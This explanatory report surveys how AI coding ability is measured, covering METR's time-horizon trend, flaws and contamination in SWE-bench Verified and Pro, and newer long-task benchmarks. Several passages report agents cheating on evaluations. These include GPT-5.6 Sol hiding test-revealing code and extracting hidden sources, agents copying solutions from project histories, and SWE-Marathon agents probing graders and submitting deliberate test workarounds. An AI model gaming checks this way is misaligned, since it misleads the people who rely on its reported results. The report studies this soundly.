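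On the old tasks, the time horizon rose from 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 to 289 minutes for Opus 4.5, or 5.7 doublings. On the new tasks, it rose by 6.5 doublings, so the revision added about three quarters of a doubling.

METR changed its testing software at the same time, replacing its own system, Vivaria, with Inspect, developed by the UK AI Security Institute. To see how much this mattered, METR ran five models on the old tasks with both systems. Under Inspect, o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78 and Opus 4.5's from 289 to 270, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Only o3 and GPT-4o had significantly different scores, both higher under Vivaria. On the new tasks, three models did about equally well under both systems. METR concludes that most of the changes in the horizons come from the change in tasks and from chance variation between runs.

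The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days partly because METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. METR combined the old horizons for these models with new ones for later models, and the combined points fit a straight line slightly less well, as one would expect if growth has sped up.

METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days on the new task suite and 129 to 211 days on the old one. The difference can matter even though the intervals overlap, because they show how much the result could vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and the new suite keeps 155 of the 170 old tasks, some of them revised. METR thinks a shift of this size after a partial change suggests that the added tasks, which it chose without a strict rule, have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

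In its March 2026 note, METR named the choice of tasks as the most important source of uncertainty in its results, ahead of any choice in the analysis. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis showed that errors in the human completion times hardly affect the trend.

### How the best models did on the longest tasks

Success counts on long tasks depend much less on the shape of a fitted curve than the measured time horizon does. METR's suite had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably, according to Cotra.

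Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 tasks (74%) at least once in several runs, but its pass rate across all attempts was lower. If "reliably" means success in all six of METR's usual runs, and the other ten tasks had between one and five successes each, the model passed between 30% and 65% of its attempts. This fits a horizon of about 12 hours quite well. A user who gave the model one of these tasks and took the first result would often have received a failed attempt.

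The model never solved only five of the tasks, which are too few to measure much stronger models. In its progress report for February, METR (2026) had already described the 1.1 suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models solved almost all of its tasks. Mythos Preview was the last point on the 1.1 chart.

Cheating made the next measurement even harder to interpret. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same basic scaffold. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

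The evaluation produced a horizon of 11 hours 18 minutes, but METR warns that the result depends heavily on how it detects and treats runs in which the model cheats. Counting those runs as passes gives the model credit for work it didn't do, while counting them as failures may make the horizon too low, since the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly had it tried. METR also says that the wording of the prompts can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's summary before publication.

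### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR published its results on the longer and more open-ended tasks. The models did worse on the open-ended ones, which require judgement. Kinniment and colleagues conclude that abilities relevant to AI research and development are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

Newsroom America reports that growth has remained exponential on tasks whose results can be checked automatically, which include most of the software work. Citing the news site The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

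These two figures agree fairly well with the older series. A working week is about 40 hours, 7.5 times Opus 4.5's horizon of a year earlier. That is 2.9 doublings in at most 12 months, or about one every four months. The comparison is rough because the two horizons come from different tasks and 40 hours is a round number.

A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is between January's estimates of 89 and 131 days. All three are well below the long-run trend of 196 days. The earlier revision showed that changing the tasks can move the doubling time by a fifth, and changing the starting year can move it by more, so these figures don't establish that growth has slowed since January.

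In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated that long-run trend and predicted that AI could do many month-long software tasks within five years, if their results carried over to real work. A month of full-time work is about 170 hours, two doublings more than a working week. At the November pace, the horizon on METR's tasks would reach that length in the middle of 2027, well before the five years are up.

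### A forecast that was too low

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The record at the time was about five hours. The trend since 2019 pointed to a little under 20 hours, but Cotra raised her median to 24 hours because recent growth might have been faster. She gave a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40.

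METR published its faster doubling times two weeks later. Starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, a doubling time of 196 days gives a time horizon of 22 hours at the end of 2026, 131 days gives 45 hours, and 89 days gives about 124 hours. Cotra's median was close to the lowest of these projections, so she had treated the recent speed-up as possible but given it little weight.

Opus 4.6 came out in early February with a horizon of about 12 hours, half of what Cotra had expected for December. On 5 March, she wrote that her forecast already seemed much too conservative. She no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of such progress. She also pointed to a few very precisely specified projects, such as writing a C compiler, which translates C code into instructions a computer can run. Agents had completed these projects imperfectly,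 but they would have taken a person working alone weeks or months.

Her new guess was more than 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it. The November results suggest that she was right to raise her forecast but may have raised it too far. A working week of 40 hours is well above 24 hours and roughly at the top of her original range. Going from 40 hours to 100 takes 1.3 doublings, or nearly five months at the November pace. Her second forecast would therefore be met only if the newest models are well ahead of the ones in METR's update.

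Cotra also questions whether human time still measures difficulty in the same way for tasks this long. Unlike an hour of debugging, a month-long project lets a team write a design document, divide the work and build the parts in parallel. Many large projects may be collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. One of her colleagues has therefore suggested measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need.

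If long projects divide up this easily, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on software projects of any size, with some agents managing and others completing the pieces. Cotra expects this to work for a surprisingly large class of projects, because agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far better records than human teams do. She doubts it will work completely, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it, and dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs that understanding might itself take two months.

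## Benchmarks built from real software issues

METR keeps most of its tasks secret, but for several years AI companies releasing a new model usually quoted its score on a different kind of benchmark, built from old issues in public software projects. Somebody once needed this work done, and each project's own tests can grade the result. However, the original solutions are also public, and the programmers wrote the tests to check only one particular fix.

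### How an old issue becomes a task

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* by filtering about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular open-source Python projects. They kept a pull request if the maintainers had merged it, it resolved an issue, and it changed the project's test files, a sign that its author had added tests for the fix. They then ran those tests with and without the fix, and kept only the pull requests where at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

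An agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. Its code must pass the tests for the fix and the project's older tests, typically about 50 of them, with no partial credit. Passing doesn't mean that a maintainer would merge the code. The human fixes average 33 changed lines, in projects that average 438,000 lines, so finding the code to change is a large part of the task.

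The best model in 2023, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. A keyword search picked out files that seemed relevant, and the model had to write the whole change in one attempt, without running any code or working as an agent. At one common setting, the search found none of the right files for almost half of the tasks. But even when Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 exactly the files that needed changing, it solved only 4.8%.

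Better scaffolds greatly raised scores. On a subset of 300 easier tasks, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early search-based scaffold and 28.3% with one called CodeR, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). By August 2024, the best agents had reached 20% on the full benchmark.

### How OpenAI screened the tasks

Some failures came from flaws in the benchmark. In one task, from the machine learning library scikit-learn, a user reports that a function ignores one of its settings. The hidden test requires a warning whose exact wording the programmers agreed on in a discussion the agent can't see, so a sensible repair without that wording fails.

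OpenAI had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers checked each task, and OpenAI dropped those in which any of the three found a serious problem, removing 68.3% of the tasks. The most common problem, which developers flagged in 61.1% of the screened tasks, was that the tests might reject valid solutions. In August 2024, OpenAI released 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new benchmark, up from 16% on the original.

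The screening removed long tasks far more often than short ones. The developers estimated that about 22% of the 1,699 tasks, or roughly 377, would take more than an hour. OpenAI kept as many of these as it could, but only 45, about one in eight, made it into Verified, compared with more than a third of the shorter tasks. Longer tasks probably leave more room for vague requirements and for tests that expect one particular design. If so, the 45 come from the part of hour-long work that is easiest to specify and check.

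The same developers estimated how long someone would need to decide on a solution and write it, assuming nothing was wrong with the task. They put 39% of the 500 tasks under 15 minutes and 52% between 15 minutes and an hour. They expected only three of the remaining 45 to take more than four hours. These are guesses, and METR's small timing check suggested that many of the shortest estimates are too low.

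The estimates do rise with the size of the fix. Brand and Denain found that the human solutions change 5 lines on average in the shortest band, 14 in the next and 50 in the band from one to four hours. They also describe the benchmark as narrow, since about 87% of the tasks are bug fixes and nearly half come from one project, the web framework Django.

### How little of the score comes from hour-long work

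The 45 longer tasks are 9% of the benchmark, so the headline score is:

score = 0.91 × (pass rate under an hour) + 0.09 × (pass rate over an hour)

A model that solved every task under an hour and none of the longer ones would score 91%. A model would score 82% whether it solved 90% of the shorter tasks and none of the longer ones, or 80% of the shorter tasks and all of the longer ones.

Models with the same overall score have differed on long tasks. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives results by time band for 88 entries, nearly all with the same minimal scaffold. Claude Sonnet 5 and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash both scored 79.6% overall, but Sonnet 5 solved 34 of the 45 long tasks and Gemini solved only 22.

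Vals AI's results start with models from 2025, by which time the best scores were already well above GPT-4o's 33.2%. The last column below combines the two longest bands, using counts worked out from the published percentages:

| Model | Released | All 500 tasks | Under 15 min (194) | 15 min – 1 h (261) | Over 1 h (45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 54.4% | 73% | 48% | 6 tasks (13%) |
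| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 69.0% | 84% | 65% | 12 tasks (27%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 76.4% | 88% | 75% | 17 tasks (38%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 78.2% | 90% | 75% | 19 tasks (42%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | by June 2026 | 88.6% | 93% | 88% | 33 tasks (73%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 96.2% | 97% | 95% | 44 tasks (98%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | by September 2026 | 97.0% | 98% | 97% | 41 tasks (91%) |

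In February 2026, one of the strongest models available still failed more than half of the tasks longer than an hour, although its overall score was 78%. By the summer, the best models solved nearly all of these tasks. GPT-5's score of 27% is lower than the 39% that METR's curve predicts for it even on four-hour tasks. Unfair tests may explain part of the difference, as may Vals AI's scaffold, which gives models only a command line.

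Each of the 45 tasks is worth 2.2 percentage points. If a model's true pass rate is 50%, chance will often move its measured rate by 10 points, and the 95% range is about 15 points either way. The two-task gap between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 is therefore very weak evidence of a difference in ability, and so is Opus 5's three-task deficit to GPT-5.6 Sol. The rise from 12 tasks passed to more than 40 is far too large to be due to chance.

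The three tasks longer than four hours are too few to rank models. Mistral Large 3, which scored 41.4% overall, solved one of them, while Opus 4.5 solved none. Scores also depend on the scaffold. Vals AI tested GPT-5.5 with three scaffolds and got overall scores of 82.6%, 76.4% and 76.2%.

### Why SWE-bench Verified wore out

The simplest problem is saturation. The top three models on Vals AI's list are only four tasks apart, and the company no longer runs the benchmark on new releases.

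OpenAI had already abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, when the best reported score was 80.9%, only six percentage points higher than six months earlier. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task.

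They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

- 35.5% had tests that were too narrow, demanding details of the code that a correct solution need not share.
- 18.8% had tests that were too wide, checking for features the description never requested.
- 5.1% had other problems.

In one of the narrow cases, from the code-checking tool Pylint, the tests import a function called get_annotation. The task description never mentions that name, so the tests crash on a working solution that calls its function something else. In one of the wide cases, from the mathematics library SymPy, the original pull request fixed three issues. The tests cover all three, but the task describes only one.

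The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed, where faulty tests are most likely. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, which is still more than the 5–10% error rate Brand and Denain had estimated for the full set the year before. They had inspected 40 tasks that none of five leading systems could solve and judged 14 of them invalid.

The second fault OpenAI found was contamination, meaning that tasks or their answers were in the models' training data. OpenAI tested for this by having GPT-5 prompt three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) for memorized material. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini produced the new rule for checking usernames and the line numbers where it belonged.

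Such knowledge can help a model pass an unfair test. One Django task requires a parameter named edit_only, which the description does not ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added a parameter with that name around version 4.1. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible.

OpenAI concluded that higher scores no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real programming ability. The evidence for contamination is strong, but the audit doesn't fully support this conclusion, because questioning the models showed that they had seen some tasks without measuring how much this raised their scores. Models also improved rapidly on METR's mostly secret tasks over the same period, so better memory of public code can't be the whole explanation.

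But Claude Opus 5 has since failed only 15 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 or so of the roughly 82 that OpenAI's reviewers found faulty. OpenAI had called those tasks extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. The model may have remembered the original fixes or become good at guessing what the hidden tests check. Unless the reviewers were much too strict, the top 15 points or so of the scale measure something other than the ability to do the task as described.

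### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had released in September 2025. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 problems from 41 actively maintained repositories, with at most 100 from any one of them. It excludes changes of just a few lines, and the human solutions average 107 lines across 4.1 files.

Deng and colleagues tried to limit contamination in two ways. The public set (731 problems) and a secret reserve (858) come from projects with licences such as the GPL, which can oblige anyone who distributes software built on the code to publish their own code. They expect this to discourage AI companies from training on the code. The other 276 problems come from private code that Scale AI obtained from start-ups.

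Deng and colleagues designed the benchmark for work that may take a professional hours to days, though this is their description of the tasks and not a measured time. The average solution has twice as much code as the average for Verified's one-to-four-hour tasks, which is consistent with that description. However, a few very large changes could be raising the average, so the typical task may be much shorter.

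One example comes from Open Library, a site that aims to have a web page for every book. Its import system looks up book details on Amazon, and the agent has to add Google Books as a fallback. Besides the task description, the agent gets a human-written list of requirements. For instance, if Google Books returns more than one match, the system must log a warning and skip the book. The list also gives the new function's name, to avoid the kind of failure seen in the Pylint task.

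Without these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, a drop that Deng and colleagues attribute to tests that reject valid solutions. The additions also mean that the benchmark mostly measures whether an agent can carry out a detailed specification, whereas a programmer would often have to work out part of that specification first.

The first top score, in September 2025, was GPT-5's 23.3%, as Deng and colleagues reported at the time. Scores have since risen quickly, but the test conditions have changed as well. The scores below that Scale AI did not produce itself come from a comparison by R&D World (2026), which took them from the companies' own reports:

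| Model | Score on the public set | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 23.3% | Scale AI, with a $2 limit per task |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 25.9% | Scale AI, with a $2 limit per task |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 41.8% | Scale AI, no cost limit |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | Scale AI, no cost limit |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | Scale AI, no cost limit |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.6% | OpenAI |
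| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.2% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 80.3% | Anthropic |

Lifting the cost limit and letting GPT-5 reason for longer raised its score from 23.3% to 41.8%. This closed about a third of the original gap to Mythos 5's 80.3% without a new model. In 73% of its failures under the cost limit, GPT-5 had submitted no solution.

The highest score Scale AI has measured itself is 61.5%, plus or minus about three points, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. Scale Labs' results page, *SWE-Bench Pro*, does not list Mythos 5. The 80.3% score dates from June 2026, and Anthropic has since released stronger coding models, including the one announced in its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

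Models did worse on the start-ups' private code. GPT-5, with medium reasoning, fell from 23.3% on the public set to 14.9%, and Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7% to 17.8%. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) interprets the lower scores as a more realistic measure of how well models handle code they have never seen. But the private tasks may be harder, and outsiders cannot check because the code is secret.

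### What is wrong with the tests in SWE-bench Pro?

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision on each, finding 200 broken (27.4%). Five engineers also reviewed every flagged task and judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). Neither figure includes broken tasks that the filter missed.

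The engineers named weak tests, which can raise scores by passing incomplete solutions, as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. The rest of the 34.1%, about 25% of tasks, have faults that are more likely to make good solutions fail. A separate audit on LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found a similar share of tasks, 15–24%, unsolvable as written.

If a quarter of the tasks are unfair in this way, an agent that relied only on the instructions would score about 75% at best. Mythos 5 scored 80.3%, so it must have passed some of the tasks that the engineers considered unfair. It may have memorized parts of the solutions during training, although OpenAI had found contamination to be rarer and milder in Pro than in Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix.

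An agent can also find the answer while it works. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had dropped Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' stored histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The technical report *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes altering the official test environment to prevent this. Scores from different companies are therefore comparable only if each company took such a precaution.

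OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing models. It attributes many of the faults in both benchmarks to their source material, issues and pull requests that people wrote for colleagues who could ask for clarification.

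## Benchmarks of work that takes hours or days

Several groups have written new tasks for testing agents, most of which take much longer than fixing a single issue. An agent may have to build a whole program, recreate an existing one, or work through a long chain of command-line steps that depend on each other. Such projects rarely come with a ready-made set of tests, so the new benchmarks have needed other ways to grade them. These benchmarks also tend to allow bigger budgets. According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, many older benchmarks limit spending to about $1–10 per attempt, even for tasks that would take a person weeks.

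OpenAI made an early attempt in 2025 with SWE-Lancer, which uses real freelance programming jobs worth a million dollars in total. Somebody was willing to pay for each job, but the price is only loosely related to how long the work takes. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also mentions SWE-EVO, a set of 48 tasks in which an agent upgrades an existing project to match its release notes, the list of changes published with a new version.

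### Rebuilding a program without its source code

Epoch AI and METR developed MirrorCode to find the largest software project that AI can complete alone. In each task, the AI must rewrite an existing program without seeing its source code. The 25 programs include small Unix utilities, cryptography software and programming language interpreters.

One of them is gotree, a toolkit for biologists who work with evolutionary trees. It has more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code. The agent gets the documentation, some example tests and a copy of gotree that it can run but not read. It has no internet access. From Epoch AI's description of the method, an attempt goes roughly like this:

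1. The agent runs gotree on inputs of its own choosing and studies the output, including the error messages.
2. It works out a structure for the whole program, since it has no original code to translate piece by piece, and starts writing.
3. It runs its code against the visible tests and fixes what fails, as often as it needs to.
4. When the conversation gets too long for the model, the scaffold condenses the earlier part and the agent carries on.
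5. After the agent submits, Epoch AI copies its code to a separate environment without the original program, so that the new version can't secretly call the old one. The output must match the original's exactly.

Agents never see about a third of the tests, so a program that merely looks up stored answers would fail.

Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree in 14 hours at a cost of $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, or about 80 to 680 working hours. Even the low end is more than six times the 12-hour horizon that METR had measured for the previous version, Opus 4.6. One reason for the gap is probably that the task is unusually well specified. The agent can run the original program to check what a command should do, which programmers can seldom do at work.

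Models have probably also seen gotree's public code in training. Epoch AI screened the programs for signs that models had memorised them, and found that models rebuilt several programs without such signs and failed on others that had them. Memorisation therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason models succeed, though Epoch AI can't rule out that it helped.

The benchmark counts a program as a solution only if it passes every test. The best AI versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001, so no AI version counts as a solution. The one test they failed covers an unusual case for a little-used command that edits dates.

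When the benchmark was released in June 2026, Opus 4.7 had a solve rate of 56%, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. All the models reliably rebuilt the small programs, but none solved any of the largest. Epoch AI estimates that the best models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. Its current leaderboard leaves out the small programs and gives each attempt up to 10 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and seven days, so newer scores aren't comparable with the launch scores.

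### Building products and larger features

SWE-Marathon, also from June 2026, has 20 tasks. They include writing a C compiler, porting the server-management system Kubernetes to another programming language, and building working imitations of Slack and Excel. The task writers estimated that each task would take a person between 40 and 400 hours. Each task has a human-written solution that passes the tests, which shows that it can be done.

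For the Slack imitation, 143 automated tests check how the server handles messages, an older chat protocol and crashes. A second AI agent then uses the product and grades its interface. The final mark is the lower of the two results, so a product whose server passes every test can still get a low mark if its interface is badly broken.

In most of the tasks, agents can also run a set of visible tests while they work. If all the tests had been hidden, Desai and colleagues would have had to write much more detailed instructions to avoid the unfair failures seen on SWE-bench.

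In tests of 13 combinations of model and scaffold, with five attempts per task, none passed more than 30%. *SWE-Marathon*, a conference talk about the benchmark (Desai, 2026), put the best score at 26%, but the public leaderboard has changed since.

Tasks in DeepSWE are smaller. The start-up Datacurve built it because its own audit found that the tests in SWE-Bench Pro had a false-positive rate of 8% and a false-negative rate of 25%. Epoch AI describes DeepSWE as 113 original tasks across 91 active open-source projects. Datacurve never submitted its solutions to those projects, which makes it less likely that models have trained on them. It also wrote each task's tests by hand to check what the software does, not how the agent wrote it. The reference solutions average 668 lines of code, about six times as many as in SWE-Bench Pro.

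GPT-5.5 led at release with 70%, sixteen points ahead of the next model, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives later scores on a revised version of the benchmark, with four newer models within two points of each other: 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra, 73.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 73.7% for Claude Opus 5 and 72.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The top score has risen by only four points, although the newer models are far stronger than GPT-5.5 on many other benchmarks. The remaining quarter of the tasks may be very hard, or some of their tests may be faulty, but we can't tell which from the scores alone.

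Models also do fairly well at rewriting working programs in another language. As of October 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led the first version of Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026) with 70%.

### Tasks chosen to be hard for agents

A low score on a long benchmark partly reflects how its makers picked the tasks. For *LongCLI-Bench* (February 2026), Feng, Sun and colleagues collected 958 university programming assignments and 50 pieces of real research and engineering work. They ran the assignments through OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which did most of them well, and threw out those that were too easy and those that were too hard to grade consistently. The final 20 tasks average more than 15,000 lines of code and over 1,000 minutes (about 17 hours) of estimated expert time.

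As on SWE-bench, an attempt must pass tests of both the new features and the existing ones. Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 shared the best score, 16.7% (10 of 60 attempts). This is not the pass rate on 17-hour tasks in general, because Feng and colleagues had removed the work that agents found easy. The result also dates from early 2026, and several generations of stronger models have come out since.

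The agents had little help and didn't work for long. Opus 4.6 spent an average of 18 minutes on each task. When Feng and colleagues showed it the test results and let it try again, for three rounds in all, its pass rate rose to 55%. A short human-written plan with no code raised the rate to 58% without retries. With the plan and up to three pieces of advice during the task, the rate reached 62%.

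The same model's pass rate on the same tasks ranged from 16.7% to 55%, depending on whether anyone gave it a plan or told it what had gone wrong. Showing it results from the grading tests is generous help. But a programmer who hands work to an agent can usually run some tests and send the work back, so the 55% may be closer to ordinary use than the 16.7%.

### Full marks or partial credit?

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, October 2026) gives partial credit on 46 command-line tasks, only some of which are software engineering. In many of them, the agent has to repair a deliberately broken project, such as a program meant to find extreme weather in climate data. Li and colleagues tested the tasks on the model DeepSeek V4 Pro in 90-minute runs and adjusted them until they were hard for it but still possible.

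They divide each task into parts and calculate an overall reward R:

R = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K)

Here r is the score on one part, from 0 to 1, and w is that part's weight. The weights are usually equal. An agent that finishes one of three equally weighted parts, half finishes another and fails the third gets (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3, or 0.5, while all-or-nothing scoring would give it zero.

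The two methods give very different impressions of the same attempts:

| Benchmark and model | Attempts with full marks | Average partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| LongCLI-Bench, DeepSeek V3.1 | 5.0% | 25% |
| LongCLI-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.7% | 47% |
| LongCLI-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 | 16.7% | 51% |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, Kimi K2.6 | 0% | 25% |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, Grok 4.5 | 19.6% | 51% |

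(The LongCLI-Bench partial credit covers only the new features.)

Opus 4.6 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.5 with partial credit, but no higher when only full marks counted. On Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, 10 of the 17 models never got full marks on any task, so all-or-nothing scoring can't rank them against each other. Kimi K2.6, one of those ten, reached 0.94 on one task with partial credit.

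Pass rates also depend on how a pass is defined. In their main results, Li and colleagues count a task as passed if its reward is at least 0.95. Grok 4.5 passes 13 of the 46 tasks (28.3%) by that standard, but would pass only nine if a perfect reward were required.

All-or-nothing scoring can also make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a project has 20 independent features, and an agent's chance of getting each one right rises from 90% to 98%. Average partial credit rises by only eight percentage points, but the chance of getting all 20 right rises from 12% to 67%. Something like this may be happening on MirrorCode, where failed attempts typically pass at least 90% of the tests. A modest gain in accuracy could then turn many of them into successes.

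Partial credit can hide what happened in individual attempts. Opus 4.6 averaged 51% on LongCLI-Bench, but it completed less than 30% of the steps in 38% of its attempts and all of them in 20%. Partial credit also makes damage to existing code look trivial. After Opus 4.6's changes, 99.1% of the checks on old features still passed on average, but in 22% of attempts the agent had broken at least one of them, which might matter more to the software's users.

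Neither kind of score measures what share of the work an agent saves. A copy of gotree that fails one test needs very little further work, while a half-finished compiler may be useless if its basic design is wrong.

### How often did agents try to cheat?

Long tasks give an agent time to look for shortcuts. Desai and colleagues had a language model read the full record of each of the 1,300 SWE-Marathon attempts and rate how suspicious it was. In 13.8% of attempts, the agent did something that looked like the start of cheating, such as probing the grading program or opening a solution file. In 132 attempts (10.2%), the submitted work contained a deliberate way around the tests.

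Models differed enormously. The rate of submitted cheats was 26% for GPT-5.5 and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7.

None of the 132 attempts to cheat got credit. Without defences, they could have raised the average score by up to ten points and GPT-5.5's by up to 26, as much as the best score Desai gave in his talk. However, a cheat that left no trace would have escaped both the tests and the audit, so Desai and colleagues treat the cheating rates they measured as minimums. They also cite an earlier finding that agents could fool the tests in more than 15% of the tasks in five major command-line benchmarks.

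Epoch AI checked MirrorCode more directly by telling an agent to get a high score by cheating. No agent succeeded with the current scaffold.

### Why the scores don't fit on one time scale

It is tempting to place these benchmarks on METR's chart, so that "70% on DeepSWE" becomes a number of hours. But their makers indicate length in very different ways:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Indication of length | Best score at release |
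|---|---|---|---|
| LongCLI-Bench | 20 | over 1,000 minutes on average (estimated) | 16.7% |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 40–400 hours (estimated) | under 30% |
| MirrorCode | 25 programs | up to months (estimated) | 56% |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 668 lines of code per solution | 70% |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench | 46 | 9.8 million tokens per attempt | 28.3% |

None of these estimates comes from timing a group of people on the tasks, as METR does for many of its own tasks. If the estimates were all on the same scale, MirrorCode should be far harder than LongCLI-Bench, but the best score on MirrorCode was more than three times as high as the best on LongCLI-Bench.

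Results for a single model also differ between benchmarks. The curve that fits METR's published 50% and 80% horizons for Opus 4.6 predicts a success rate of about 45% on a 17-hour task, but the model scored 16.7% on LongCLI-Bench. Task selection probably explains much of the gap, and the short running times may explain some of the rest.

The type of work matters as well. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash are practically tied on DeepSWE, but on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, OpenAI reports 57.9% for Astra and 19.1% for Gemini. Converting the scores into hours would therefore put Gemini level with Astra on one benchmark and far behind it on the other.

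Token counts are a poor substitute for human time as a measure of task length. SWE-Marathon attempts averaged 27.2 million tokens, but the median was 7.6 million and the longest used 877 million. The models wrote only about 0.5% of the total, and most of the rest was repeated conversation history. On the same tasks, GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.4 million tokens per attempt with one scaffold and 4.8 million with another.

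The samples are also small. SWE-Marathon has 20 tasks, with five attempts at each. Desai and colleagues calculate their error bars by treating all 100 attempts as independent, which gives a score of 26% a standard error of about four points. But METR's data showed that repeated attempts at one task tend to end the same way. If they always did, there would be only 20 independent observations, and the standard error would be about ten points.

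Time limits for each attempt range from 90 minutes on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench to seven days on the current MirrorCode leaderboard. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes long tasks with a limit of 20 hours. In SWE-Marathon, agents have between two and ten hours but aren't told the limit. Running out of time accounted for 31% of the 526 failures that Desai and colleagues classified. On Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, MiniMax M3 averaged 90.0 minutes per task, so virtually all its attempts must have run into the limit. It solved three of the 46 tasks, and it is unknown how many more it would have solved with a day for each.

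## Why success falls as tasks get longer, and why it has risen

A long task gives an agent more chances to go wrong. If a single mistake ruins the result, and mistakes are equally likely at every stage, then success should fall with length the way a radioactive sample decays, by half over every fixed period. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that METR's results follow this pattern. Each agent then has a half-life h, measured in human time, which is the same thing as its 50% time horizon. On a task of length t:

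P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. This would explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't reliably do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of getting each day's work right, it has only a 25% chance of getting both days right.

Ord's main argument for his formula was that it is simpler than METR's, with one adjustable number instead of two. It seemed to fit the results of six agents about as well, though he had not compared the two formally. It also explains why 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, because halving the failure rate doubles both. If the formula holds, it is probably because long tasks consist of subtasks that must all succeed and agents rarely recover from a mistake.

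### Testing the constant rate on GPT-5

Under a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon is always 0.322 times the 50% horizon. GPT-5's first published 50% horizon of 137 minutes therefore implies an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR's figure was 25. The two curves also disagree about long tasks:

| Human time | Constant failure rate | METR's fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 93% | 86% |
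| 1 hour | 74% | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 30% | 39% |
| 8 hours | 9% | 26% |
| 30 hours | 0.01% | 11% |
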